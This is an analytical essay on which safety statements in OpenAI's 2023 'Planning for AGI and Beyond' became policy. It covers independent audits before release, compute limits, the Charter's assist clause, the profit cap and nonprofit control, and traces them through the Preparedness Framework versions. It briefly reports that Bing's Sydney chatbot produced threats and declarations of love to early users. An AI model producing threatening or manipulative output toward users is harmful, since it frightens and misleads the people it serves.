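# OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and Beyond": which of its safety statements became policy

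## What the essay said and how it came to be written

*Planning for AGI and beyond* is a short essay by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which the company published on its website on 24 February 2023. It describes how OpenAI intended to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Altman meant AI systems "generally smarter than humans". He wrote that outside bodies should audit companies like OpenAI before they release new systems. He added that outsiders might one day need to review a system before its developer starts to train it, and that the leading developers might need to agree to limit how fast their use of computing power grows.

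More than three years later, readers can compare those sentences with what OpenAI did and ask which became policy, which OpenAI dropped, and whether anyone was entitled to hold the company to them. The answers depend largely on the exact wording and partly on who was speaking. Altman signed the essay, but he wrote it as "we" throughout and published it on the company's site.

### The setting

When the essay appeared, OpenAI had been famous for about three months. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the chatbot reached a million users in as little as five days (Bove, *Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT ‘breaks capitalism’*, 2023). In early February 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, added a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model to its Bing search engine. Early users got it to produce threats and declarations of love under its internal name, Sydney. In *Don't "Plan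 for AGI" Yet* (2023), a reply to Altman prompted by the two chatbots, Bashir argued that such systems still had fundamental limitations. On 14 March, eighteen days after the essay, OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model. OpenAI therefore had a major release nearly ready when Altman wrote about audits before release.

OpenAI had not yet published a policy that tied such a release to measured dangers. Its main public statement of principle was its Charter of April 2018, a page of general aims. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted OpenAI's description of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is easier to test than "generally smarter than humans", though neither description includes a test.

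The Charter did contain one quite definite promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI undertook to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave a typical condition, a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. Altman leaned on this clause in the essay. (OpenAI published new principles in April 2026, and a press account on Index.vn reports that they no longer mention stepping aside.)

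### The argument

Altman begins by saying that AGI could increase abundance, speed up the world economy and help people discover new scientific knowledge. He then lists the risks of misuse, drastic accidents and disruption of society. Because the upside is so great, OpenAI does not think it possible or desirable to stop development forever, so society and the developers "have to figure out how to get it right". The rest of the essay assumes that someone will build AGI. It sets out three principles: AGI should help humanity flourish; people should share its benefits, access to it and its governance widely and fairly; and developers should get through the "massive risks" by learning from weaker versions first.

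That last principle leads into the essay's longest argument, which is for gradual deployment. OpenAI wanted to release successively stronger systems and learn from operating them in the real world, because it believed "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". Altman argues that people, governments and institutions need time to see what the systems do, adapt the economy and write regulation, and that they should do so while the stakes are fairly low. He also writes that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, so a developer that doesn't use its systems in the world has little evidence to plan with. Frequent releases, he argues, give it a "tight feedback loop" for finding its mistakes.

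A note to the essay adds an argument about timing. AGI might come soon or late, and the step from the first AGI to much more powerful successors (the "takeoff") might be fast or slow. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was an early AGI with a slow takeoff. They expected developers to coordinate more easily if AGI came early, and they worried about a "compute overhang", computing power that builds up in the meantime and that a sudden advance in methods could put to use all at once. On this view, moving quickly now is a form of caution. That conclusion suits a company that wants to move quickly, but it may still be right.

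Altman attached several qualifications to the case for release. OpenAI described itself as "becoming increasingly cautious with the creation and deployment of our models". Some people in the field thought the dangers were fictitious, but OpenAI said it would "operate as if these risks are existential", meaning risks to humanity's survival or its whole future. The essay added that the balance between the good and the harm of releasing models could shift, for instance if releases empowered malicious people or accelerated an unsafe race, and that OpenAI "would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" in that case.

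The second of OpenAI's short-term priorities was alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Altman's example of progress is the move from the first GPT-3, a model that continued whatever text a user typed, to InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions. OpenAI planned to use AI first to help people check the outputs of more complex models, and later to find better alignment methods. It expected to need new techniques as models grew stronger, and tests to show when the existing ones were failing. Altman defends doing safety research at a company that builds ever stronger systems by arguing that safety and capability are correlated, and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. But he adds that it is important that "the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases", though he does not say how to measure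 that ratio.

"Planning for AGI and Beyond" also proposes that society agree on very wide bounds for what AI may do, and that individual users have a lot of discretion within them. No institution existed that could set such bounds, so OpenAI planned to experiment with ways of gathering outside input.

The third priority was a "global conversation" on how to govern the systems, distribute their benefits and share access. Altman proposes no forum or procedure for it. He is more specific about OpenAI's own structure, which he presents as a safeguard. The Charter had a clause on assisting others instead of racing them. A cap on shareholders' returns was meant to weaken the motive to release something catastrophically dangerous for profit. A nonprofit governed the company and could override its for-profit interests, and could even cancel its obligations to shareholders if safety required it.

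### Audits, training and compute

The four-sentence paragraph directly after the essay's description of OpenAI's structure contains most of what later readers have treated as the company's safety promises.

In a training run, a developer's software feeds a model large amounts of text, or sets it many tasks, and after each batch adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve its outputs. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the compute before the run begins, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. This makes compute attractive to anyone who wants to set rules in advance.

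Release comes later than training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates three stages: research, in which the company trains and tests a model in a closed environment; internal deployment, in which employees use the model for practical work; and external deployment, in which people and organisations outside the company get access. Altman's word "releasing" most naturally means external deployment. An audit before release can therefore take place when the model has existed for months and the company's staff already rely on it. Reviewers before training would have no model to examine, only the developer's plans, its forecasts and its record with earlier models.

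OpenAI thinks it is important that "efforts like ours submit to independent audits before releasing new systems", and adds that it "will talk about this in more detail later this year". This is the only statement in the essay with a date. Altman also writes that it may become important "at some point" for developers to get an "independent review" before they start training a new system, and for the leading developers to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models".

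That limit applies to how fast training compute grows, so it is weaker than a cap. If each new generation of models takes ten times the compute of the one before, developers who agreed on a factor of three would still eventually train models of any given size. They would get there later, with more intermediate steps at which to notice trouble, which fits the case for a gradual transition. The proposal also depends on other companies, since Altman writes of an agreement among "the most advanced efforts" and does not offer a limit that OpenAI would keep alone.

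In the two remaining sentences, Altman calls for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, judge a model safe to release or withdraw one already in use, and he thinks it is important for major governments to have "insight about training runs above a certain scale". He doesn't specify the scale. The news outlet The Decoder put this second point in its headline, *OpenAI's CEO says governments should be aware of AI training*. Its article also reported the ideas about training review and growth limits, but didn't mention the sentence on audits before release.

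The essay closes with the long term. OpenAI asks for "great scrutiny of all efforts attempting to build AGI" and for public consultation on major decisions. Altman expects progress to continue past the first AGI. A system able to speed up its own development could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, so he thinks "coordination among AGI efforts to slow down at critical junctures" will likely be important. Even if the technical problems don't require slowing down, society may need the time. He again doesn't say who would decide that a juncture was critical.

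### How the text was made

Altman thanked ten people and the OpenAI team for reviewing drafts. Two of the ten, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, sat on the board of the nonprofit that governed OpenAI. Two were Microsoft executives: Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, and Brad Smith, its president. Paul Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI before leaving to found his own research organisation. Jack Clark had left OpenAI and co-founded its competitor Anthropic. The others were Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; Allan Dafoe, a governance researcher at DeepMind; Brian Chesky of Airbnb; and Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards AGI as likely to kill everyone unless developers change course.

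The people on this list did not necessarily endorse the essay. Soares soon published the comments he had sent Altman alongside the final wording, and his account is the best public evidence of how the text changed. He praised several passages, including the one on treating the risks as existential, but he thought his disagreements with Altman were major. In particular, he doubted that releasing weak systems would prevent the sudden changes he feared. He had hoped for an exchange but did not get one, and his impression was that Altman had cut or reworded sentences to allow for more views without engaging with the arguments behind those views.

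Soares and his co-worker Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it very important that a company building AGI have a plan and say what it was. Some time earlier, a colleague of Soares, Rob Bensinger, had written with Soares's endorsement to express strong support for OpenAI's decision to publish another document, *Our approach to alignment research*, even though Soares and Yudkowsky disagreed with its plan. Altman's draft referred to that document in a sentence near the end, which he deleted.

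One of the changes clarified but also narrowed what OpenAI can be said to have promised. In the draft, OpenAI said it would change "our plans" if the balance of good and harm shifted. Soares found this too vague and asked Altman to spell it out, and the published sentence adds "around continuous deployment". The draft could have covered plans to train new models or to build AGI at all, while the published version covers only plans to release models. OpenAI still did not specify what would count as a shift in the balance.

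Most of the other revisions brought the essay closer to Soares's views. He had objected that capabilities run far ahead of alignment, and Altman added a sentence about improving the ratio between the two. The draft described releasing weaker systems as a way to "avoid" a situation with only one chance to get things right, while the final version describes it only as a way to "minimize" such situations. Altman also removed a short definition of alignment as a model reliably following its users' intentions, without replacing it. This doesn't prove that Soares caused the changes, since nine other people also commented and their comments are not public.

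Soares's published comments do not mention the paragraph on audits, training review and compute. The paragraph may have been in the draft he read without prompting any comment, or Altman may have added it afterwards, perhaps at another reviewer's suggestion. Soares also withheld some passages of the draft at Altman's request. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the sentence on audits was once firmer, or who wanted it there. Some readers were wary of the essay from the start. Astral Codex Ten, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared it to a fine statement on climate change from ExxonMobil.

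### The policy that followed

OpenAI published its formal policy on severe risks almost ten months later. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and requires stronger safeguards, or a halt, when a model crosses a set threshold. The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), appeared on 18 December 2023, and a rewritten version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April 2025. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August 2026, the company announced that it would revise the policy again to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment.

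The beta version links to the essay twice, once at the words "iterative deployment", OpenAI's usual name for releasing stronger models step by step, and once on the page about models that act autonomously. OpenAI also reworks one of Altman's sentences in the introduction, writing that as its systems get closer to AGI, it is "becoming even more careful about the development of our models". When drafting the policy, OpenAI evidently treated the essay as the standard account of its approach to deployment. The links don't establish that the policy adopted the essay's other statements, so those on audits, training review and compute have to be checked one at a time.

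## Deciding what each statement bound OpenAI to

Whether OpenAI kept its word depends on what its word was. Altman wrote opinions, plans, descriptions and one dated promise in the same "we", sometimes in the same sentence, and it is easy to remember all of them as promises. Four steps help to separate them:

1. Fix the wording, and compare copies of the essay for later edits.
2. Ask who is speaking, Altman or OpenAI.
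3. Identify the act, the actor, the trigger (the event that makes a statement start to require action) and any date.
4. Decide what OpenAI would have to do, or fail to do, to breach the statement.

The fourth step is best done before looking at what OpenAI did later, because someone who already has a verdict in mind will be tempted to pick the test that gives it.

### The wording

OpenAI may have edited the essay on its site since publishing it in February 2023. A user of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, posted an early copy under the title *Sam Altman: Planning for AGI and beyond*. The paragraph on audits, training review and compute is identical in both versions.

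OpenAI made one visible change to Altman's essay, adding a note at the top, dated 28 October 2025, that the post "contains outdated information about our structure" and directing readers to a newer page. It left the original text in place and gave no such warning about its statements on audits, training or compute. Its failure to withdraw those statements is weak evidence that it was reaffirming them, because it had just completed a corporate reorganisation and had an obvious reason to flag only its structure.

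In a note to the essay, Altman gives two examples of OpenAI changing its mind. The founders had not expected scaling (building ever larger models) to matter so much, and when it did, they concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money and designed a new structure. They had also once thought they should release everything, but now thought that was wrong. Readers therefore had fair warning that OpenAI revises its plans, which weakens any claim that the essay's undated intentions were permanently binding. The warning does little to excuse missing a deadline ten months away.

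### Altman or OpenAI

The essay reads as a company statement, since its "we" has shareholders, a Charter and a nonprofit that governs it, and so can only mean OpenAI. The company filed the essay under "Safety" on its news pages. In March 2026, its About page linked to the essay as "Our plan for AGI", beside the link to "Our Charter", as the saved copy in Longterm Wiki's *About OpenAI* shows. OpenAI's *About* page still uses the essay's opening sentence to state the company's vision for AGI.

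OpenAI's staff also repeated the essay's language to politicians. On 6 December 2023, Aleksander Mądry, who led the company's new team studying catastrophic risks, Preparedness, submitted a written statement to the AI Insight Forum, a series of Senate meetings that Senator Chuck Schumer convened. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) wrote that AGI could "increase abundance and serve as a great force multiplier for human innovation", and introduced the claim with "As we have said before". Altman had written of "increasing abundance" and of "a great force multiplier for human ingenuity and creativity". Mądry also described iterative deployment in nearly the essay's terms, as the careful release of "successively more powerful" systems. So Mądry, speaking for OpenAI, treated at least these parts of the essay as things the company had said.

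However, he did not repeat the sentences on audits, training review or compute. He also borrowed from the Charter, including its line that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", so he was probably reusing company language rather than reporting on how OpenAI was carrying out the essay.

The essay lacks the procedures of a policy. Altman names no office to arrange an audit and nobody to decide when training review should begin. He mentions no board resolution, and there is no public sign of one. Two directors read a draft, but that does not amount to a board vote. By contrast, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI was still writing when Mądry described it to the forum, would have a team to run it, regular tests and reports, an internal advisory body, and "procedural commitments and thresholds" that trigger changes in how OpenAI secures, develops and deploys its models.

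The most reasonable reading is that the essay states OpenAI's position and isn't a formal policy. OpenAI can't disown the essay as one man's opinion, but the company is bound only to what it says.

OpenAI has since published similar statements. In April 2026, Altman set out five principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). That June, he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented "our plan" in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). Neither text mentions the 2023 essay or independent audits before release. Altman promised in April that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not explain how the new principles relate to the older documents. A reader in late 2026 can't tell whether OpenAI regards the essay as current.

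### Act, actor, trigger and date

Small words decide most of the cases. The verb "commit" does not appear in the body of the essay.

In the sentence on audits, the act (submitting to an independent audit) and the trigger (the release of a new system) are fairly clear. The actor is "efforts like ours", which must include OpenAI. But the main verb is "think", so the sentence only expresses OpenAI's opinion that it is important for a group it belongs to to submit to audits.

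An opinion about what companies should do is less binding than a promise. This distinction can seem too lawyerly, because opinions also create expectations. If a restaurant owner tells the newspapers that restaurants like his should let inspectors in before they open a new kitchen, his customers will expect to see inspectors, and he at least embarrasses himself if he opens without them. That seems a good reason to record conduct that is inconsistent with an opinion as well as conduct that breaks a promise. But the owner can still say that he meant the whole trade should do it together, or that he has changed his mind. He could give neither answer if he had said "we will let inspectors in before we open in May".

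The second half of the same sentence is a promise of that firmer kind, because it commits OpenAI to saying more "later this year", which meant by the end of 2023. It is the most definite commitment in the essay, but it required very little of OpenAI, which could have kept it by publishing a post explaining why audits were premature.

Altman hedges twice on training review and compute limits, writing that "at some point, it may be important" to have them. He doesn't say who would commission the review, and OpenAI could not conclude an agreement on compute by itself. Even if that point arrived, the sentence would imply only that review or a limit was important, not that OpenAI would act on it.

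The statements on deployment are more mixed. "We want to deploy them" expresses an intention. That OpenAI is "becoming increasingly cautious" is a claim about its conduct at the time, but Altman offers no measure of caution. The undertaking to "operate as if these risks are existential" applies to OpenAI but specifies no definite act, because people who agree that a risk is existential disagree widely about what to do. The statement that OpenAI would change its deployment plans if the balance of good and harm shifted is closer to a commitment. It is a conditional promise with an actor and a rough description of the act, but Altman doesn't say who would judge whether the balance had shifted, and in practice it would be OpenAI.

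Altman says there should be public standards for when to stop training a model, release it or withdraw it, and that governments should have insight into large training runs. OpenAI could help with both, but he doesn't say that it will.

A few of the smaller plans are easier to trace. OpenAI planned to "run experiments for external input" on what AI should be allowed to do, and by December 2023 Mądry was listing "facilitating democratic inputs to AI" among OpenAI's current work.

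### What would count as a breach

OpenAI has breached a statement if it said it would do something specific, the trigger has occurred or the deadline has passed, and OpenAI has not done it. If it only gave an opinion, conduct inconsistent with that opinion is open to fair criticism but is not a breach. Where OpenAI itself decides whether a condition has been met, the clearest evidence is an announcement by the company that it has been met. Without one, a critic has to argue both that the condition was met and that OpenAI should have recognised it.

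The table applies this test to the essay's statements and, for comparison, to the Charter's clause on assisting a rival.

| Statement | Who would act | Trigger or date | Kind of statement | What would breach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits before release | "Efforts like ours", OpenAI included | Each new release | Opinion that covers OpenAI | Nothing, but a release without an audit would be inconsistent with it |
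| More detail about audits | OpenAI | "Later this year", so by 31 December 2023 | Dated promise | Giving no further detail by then |
| Independent review before training | Not stated | "At some point" | Opinion about a possible future need | Nothing |
| Limit on the growth of training compute | "The most advanced efforts", by agreement | "At some point" | Opinion about a possible future need | Nothing |
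| Release of successively stronger systems | OpenAI | None | Intention | Nothing, but keeping its strongest systems back for years would reverse it |
| Growing caution | OpenAI | Already under way in February 2023 | Claim about present conduct | Nothing, but the claim could be false |
| Change of deployment plans | OpenAI | A shift in the balance of good and harm | Conditional promise | Carrying on unchanged after the shift |
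| Public standards for stopping, releasing and withdrawing models | Not stated | None | Opinion about what should exist | Nothing |
| Government insight into training runs | Major governments | Runs "above a certain scale" | Opinion about what others should have | Nothing, but hiding such runs would be inconsistent with it |
| Capped returns | OpenAI | In force when Altman wrote | Factual claim | Nothing, but the claim could be false |
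| Nonprofit control | OpenAI's nonprofit | In force when Altman wrote | Factual claim | Nothing, but the claim could be false |
| Charter: stop competing and assist | OpenAI | A suitable rival close to AGI first | Commitment | Continuing to compete with that rival |

OpenAI could therefore breach only two of the essay's statements listed here, the promise to say more about audits and the promise to change its deployment plans. This test rewards vagueness, because a company that writes "at some point" escapes a charge it would face if it had given a firm date. But the remedy is to criticise the vagueness and ask why a developer that expected to act on a view did not say when, rather than to supply a date that Altman left out.

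### The Charter's assist clause

The Charter shows that OpenAI knew how to write a commitment. Its clause on assisting a rival project says "we commit", where Altman wrote "we think". The clause states who must act, what they must do and when, and an outsider can tell that OpenAI would breach it by racing against a project that it admits is responsible and close to building AGI.

The trigger is still vague, because the Charter offers a better-than-even chance of success within two years only as what a typical condition "might be". Astral Codex Ten asked in 2023 who would decide that a project had such a chance, what AGI means here, and which projects are value-aligned. It recommended that OpenAI publish firmer plans in advance so that nobody could change the criteria later. These questions have become more pressing. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that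 follows OpenAI's restructuring, Altman said in a recent interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, a rival a few months behind would probably have a better-than-even chance of getting there within two years. OpenAI could reply that the clause covers only a project that gets close "before we do", or that the rival isn't value-aligned, and the Charter doesn't appoint anyone to settle the dispute.

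The clause also has legal support that the essay lacks. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's former for-profit company, under which the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions. Under the *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025), the new company must publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Delaware News (2025) summarises Delaware's condition as requiring the company to use those principles. OpenAI can therefore no longer treat the Charter as outdated, though it is hard to say whether a state official would ever try to enforce the assist clause on this basis.

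OpenAI has said almost nothing about the clause. The closest statement in its April 2026 principles is that Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Collaborating with rivals would require much less of OpenAI than ceasing to compete with them. Not For Private Gain found the Charter still on OpenAI's site in September 2026 with the clause intact, and asked the company to confirm that it still stands by the clause and to describe what it has done to prepare. There is no public record of OpenAI declaring that a rival had met the condition.

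### What became of the profit cap and nonprofit control

Altman also offered the cap on returns and the nonprofit's control as reasons for trust. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that investors and employees could earn a capped return and that any returns above the cap would belong to the nonprofit.

OpenAI did not break a promise by reorganising, because the essay only described how the company was structured at the time. But the profit cap was part of Altman's argument that OpenAI had less incentive to take dangerous risks for profit. Removing the cap would also remove that reason to trust OpenAI.

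In December 2024, OpenAI said its board was evaluating a new structure in which the for-profit's success would support the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain, which compared the old structure, this proposal and the final outcome, concluded that the proposal would have ended the assist clause by default. OpenAI changed its plan for control in May 2025, after discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. It said the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the for-profit, and added, "That will not change." This is a firmer commitment about control than anything in the essay.

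The company completed the reorganisation on 28 October 2025. The for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to pursue a stated mission and to consider people other than its shareholders. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all holders now own the same kind of ordinary stock. At closing the Foundation held 26 per cent, Microsoft roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to further shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

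The cap is therefore gone. Under the 2019 arrangement, if OpenAI had become enormously valuable, the nonprofit would have owned everything above the investors' limits. Now about three quarters of any gain goes to the other shareholders, before counting the warrant, however large the gain. In exchange, the Foundation got a stake that Not For Private Gain put at close to $200 billion in September 2026, and it can start spending the money sooner. This benefits the charity but does not restrain the incentive that Altman said the cap was there to limit.

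Nonprofit control survived in a narrower form. The Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group. On safety and security matters, those directors may consider only the mission, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays twice. On other matters, the directors may weigh shareholders' interests, whereas Altman had written that the nonprofit could override "any" for-profit interests and even cancel obligations to shareholders. OpenAI does not mention a power to cancel those obligations in its account of the new structure.

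The Foundation's control may not be independent in practice. Every Foundation director except Kolter also sits on the board of the company that the Foundation is meant to oversee. The 2025 conditions require OpenAI to have a second director who serves only the Foundation within a year, but in September 2026, a few weeks before the deadline, it had not named one. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI as compliant on the Foundation's formal powers but found no evidence of staff dedicated to supervising the company. It also asked whether those powers would survive the public share offering that OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

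### Five outcomes

The rest of the analysis uses five terms for what became of a statement.

- Adopted: OpenAI wrote the statement into a formal policy or made it a regular practice, with substantially the same act, actor and trigger.
- Adopted in altered form: OpenAI did part of what it described, or did it at a different time or through different people. Nonprofit control belongs here, if one counts the survival of an existing arrangement as adoption.
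- Dropped: OpenAI withdrew the statement, or replaced it with something incompatible, as with the profit cap. Silence alone is weak evidence of this.
- Revived: OpenAI returned to the statement after dropping it or leaving it unused for a long time.
- Never triggered: the statement depends on a condition that has not arrived, so far as anyone can show. The assist clause is the clearest case.

These outcomes don't determine whether OpenAI broke a promise. It can drop an opinion without breaking one, and it could adopt a policy two years after missing the deadline for it. A statement can also have more than one outcome over time. "Never triggered" needs care, because a company that decides whether its own condition has been met can keep a statement in that category indefinitely by never announcing that it has.

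A later policy may resemble the essay without having come from it. The power of OpenAI's safety committee to halt a release fits Altman's wish for standards on when a model is safe to release, but the two attorneys general made that power a condition of the reorganisation. Mądry described the work on preparedness as another way of meeting the voluntary commitments on AI safety that OpenAI made in July 2023. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 specifically to comply with a Californian law and a European code of practice. Laws, accidents, competitors and new employees could each have led to a similar text even if Altman had never written the essay. A citation of the essay, distinctive shared wording or testimony from someone who drafted the policy would be decent evidence that the policy came from the essay, but a later date and a shared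 subject are not enough.

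## Checking the statement on independent audits before release

Altman's sentence on audits before release ends with a promise to say more "later this year", the only dated promise in the essay. That promise is easier to check than the rest of the sentence, because only public statements from the ten months left in that year can count towards it.

### What OpenAI said about audits in 2023

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) told a subcommittee in May that OpenAI thought it important for independent experts to validate its approach to safety, and for independent assessments to inform its decisions "at least in part". He gave GPT-4 as an example. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving the model, and had asked outside experts to look for problems such as invented facts, disinformation and information about weapons. It had also arranged for the Alignment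 Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's nonprofit, to do a preliminary evaluation of whether GPT-4 could carry out certain autonomous actions. Altman added that OpenAI was "exploring additional possibilities for external validation and testing".

These sentences resemble the one in the essay, but they are about validation and testing. In the written testimony, Altman used the word "audit" only for OpenAI's security controls, which protect its models and data from theft and misuse. He cited the essay for a different point, that OpenAI would be increasingly cautious. He also suggested that the government consider licensing or registering the developers of the most powerful models. He said these developers should meet safety requirements that included "internal and external testing prior to release", which matches the essay's timing but calls for tests instead of audits.

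In July OpenAI and other AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), these included internal and external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm, in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* contains the same text. Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. Altman had only given an opinion, whereas OpenAI had now made a commitment, but to outside testing rather than independent audits.

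At the end of October, OpenAI published a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The statement reported progress on the July commitments and described the Preparedness Framework OpenAI was developing, according to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023).

The beta version of that framework appeared on 18 December, thirteen days before the deadline. It introduced a scorecard, a table in which OpenAI would rate its models' risk in several categories, such as cybersecurity, before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI wrote that "Scorecard evaluations (and corresponding mitigations) will be audited by qualified, independent third-parties". The auditors would check that OpenAI reported its results accurately, by reproducing the findings or reviewing the methods. They would do so as often as the company's Safety Advisory Group specified, or when OpenAI's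 leadership or board asked.

With this clause, OpenAI kept the promise. Altman had undertaken only to "talk about this in more detail", and the clause adds what the auditors would check, why, and by which of two methods, none of which is in the essay. Still, one sentence on the second-last page of text is very little for ten months, and it doesn't specify which auditor would examine OpenAI's next model or against what standard. In *OpenAI Preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an early reader quoted the clause as the only relevant thing in the document and wished for a stronger commitment to outside assessment of unreleased models. Had OpenAI published the framework in January, it would have had to rely on the Senate testimony to show that it had kept the promise, and that would have been weak evidence because the testimony is about outside validation in general.

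### How an audit differs from an outside test

Directly below the audit clause, OpenAI separately promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" so that outsiders could test its models in more depth. It evidently regarded auditing and outside testing as different activities.

If OpenAI reports that a new model poses a medium risk in cybersecurity, an outside tester would give the model hacking tasks and count how many it completes. An auditor would check whether OpenAI ran the evaluations its report describes, ran them on the most dangerous version of the model, and recorded the results correctly. The tester might therefore find nothing alarming even though the report was wrong, while the auditor might approve a report that correctly described a model as very dangerous.

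Six questions help to tell the two apart in practice.

1. Scope: do the outsiders check the developer's claims and procedures, or only what the model can do?
2. Access: can they see the evidence the developer relied on, and talk to the people who produced it?
3. Standard: do they judge against criteria that existed beforehand?
4. Independence: who chooses them, pays them and decides what they may look at?
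5. Publication: can they tell the public what they found without the developer's consent?
6. Power to delay: does the release have to wait for their result?

Altman's sentence doesn't settle all of these. He didn't mention publication, and "submit to" and "before releasing" only suggest that a developer would have to wait for the auditor. It would be unfair to fault OpenAI for not giving auditors a veto, since Altman never proposed one. But he did write "independent" and "audits", and neither word easily fits a check that has no standard and lets the developer decide what the checker may see.

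Outsiders have tested OpenAI's major models since GPT-4, but not every outside test is an audit. People often confuse the two because "independent experts examined the model before release" is true and close to what Altman said. Still, OpenAI has not ignored the essay altogether. Outside tests have become more thorough over the years, and some have come close to an audit on one or two of the six questions.

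### What became of the audit clause

The clause in the beta framework was weaker than "will be audited" suggests. It set no date and did not tie audits to releases, and the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, would choose how often audits took place. The leadership would make the final decisions on audits, and the board could overrule it. In one of the framework's two worked examples, a newly trained model turns out to be highly persuasive, OpenAI adds safeguards, and a third-party audit confirms that they work before the company approves the model for release. This is very close to what Altman had described, but OpenAI added in brackets the condition "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

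The framework stayed in force in this form for sixteen months, and there is no public record of a scorecard audit in that time. OpenAI didn't breach the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group could set the interval between audits at any length. But without public evidence of an audit, the clause did little to make OpenAI's reports more credible.

For part of the period there was no public scorecard to audit. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it said the model did not score above medium risk in any category, but it did not give the level for each one. By June critics were complaining that OpenAI had published neither a scorecard nor a report on the underlying evaluations in the six months since the beta framework. That August OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4o, its report on the model's tests and safeguards. The card included most of what one persistent critic had asked for,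 although he still found too little in it about the Preparedness evaluations.

He had regarded publication of the scorecard as an explicit commitment. The wording doesn't quite support him, because OpenAI had promised to maintain a scorecard and make its reports visible to the board and inside the company, but had not expressly promised to publish them. His criticism was still fair, because OpenAI was asking people to accept its conclusion about GPT-4o while the model was already in use and the evidence was not available. Publishing a scorecard is also different from having it audited, since the scorecard is the document an auditor would check.

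OpenAI (2025) announced in a February 2025 update for the AI summit in Paris that it was revising the framework. It still described the scorecard as its way of measuring each risk before and after safeguards, and listed "external expert reviews" and red-teaming among its methods.

The new version came out on 15 April 2025 without the audit clause. Three provisions on outside scrutiny took its place, and OpenAI has discretion over every one of them:

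- If OpenAI judges that a release warrants deeper testing of dangerous capabilities, it will work with third parties to evaluate the model independently "when available and feasible".
- If it judges that a release warrants outside stress-testing of the safeguards, and high-quality testing is available, it will work with third parties on that.
- The Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to get independent expert opinion on the evidence put before it.

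The provision on expert opinion is the closest of these to the old clause, because the experts would examine OpenAI's evidence. But they would advise the group, and OpenAI did not commit to publishing their advice. The other two provisions are about testing. Under the beta version, someone outside OpenAI was supposed to check whether the company reported its results accurately, and the 2025 version does not require this.

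By 2025, OpenAI had removed auditors from the part of its policy that deals with what a model can do, but kept them for protecting the model against theft. An appendix lists practices that OpenAI "will require" for models with a High level of dangerous capability, including regular validation of security controls by third-party auditors. One plausible reason for the difference is that security auditing is an established trade with recognised standards, several of which OpenAI names, while nobody had agreed on a standard for auditing evaluations of dangerous capabilities. That is a respectable reason for writing a more cautious clause, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI removed the old one without comment.

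The change log at the back of the 2025 framework doesn't mention the audits. Its twelve "key changes" include a decision to give lower priority to safety drills, which the beta had put in the same short list of accountability measures as the audits. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the new version, doesn't mention the audits either. It does explain that the scorecard is now called a Capabilities Report, and it promises that the company will continue to publish its findings with each frontier release "just as we've done for GPT‑4o" and five later systems. This overstates what happened with GPT-4o, because OpenAI didn't publish those findings until August, after the model's release.

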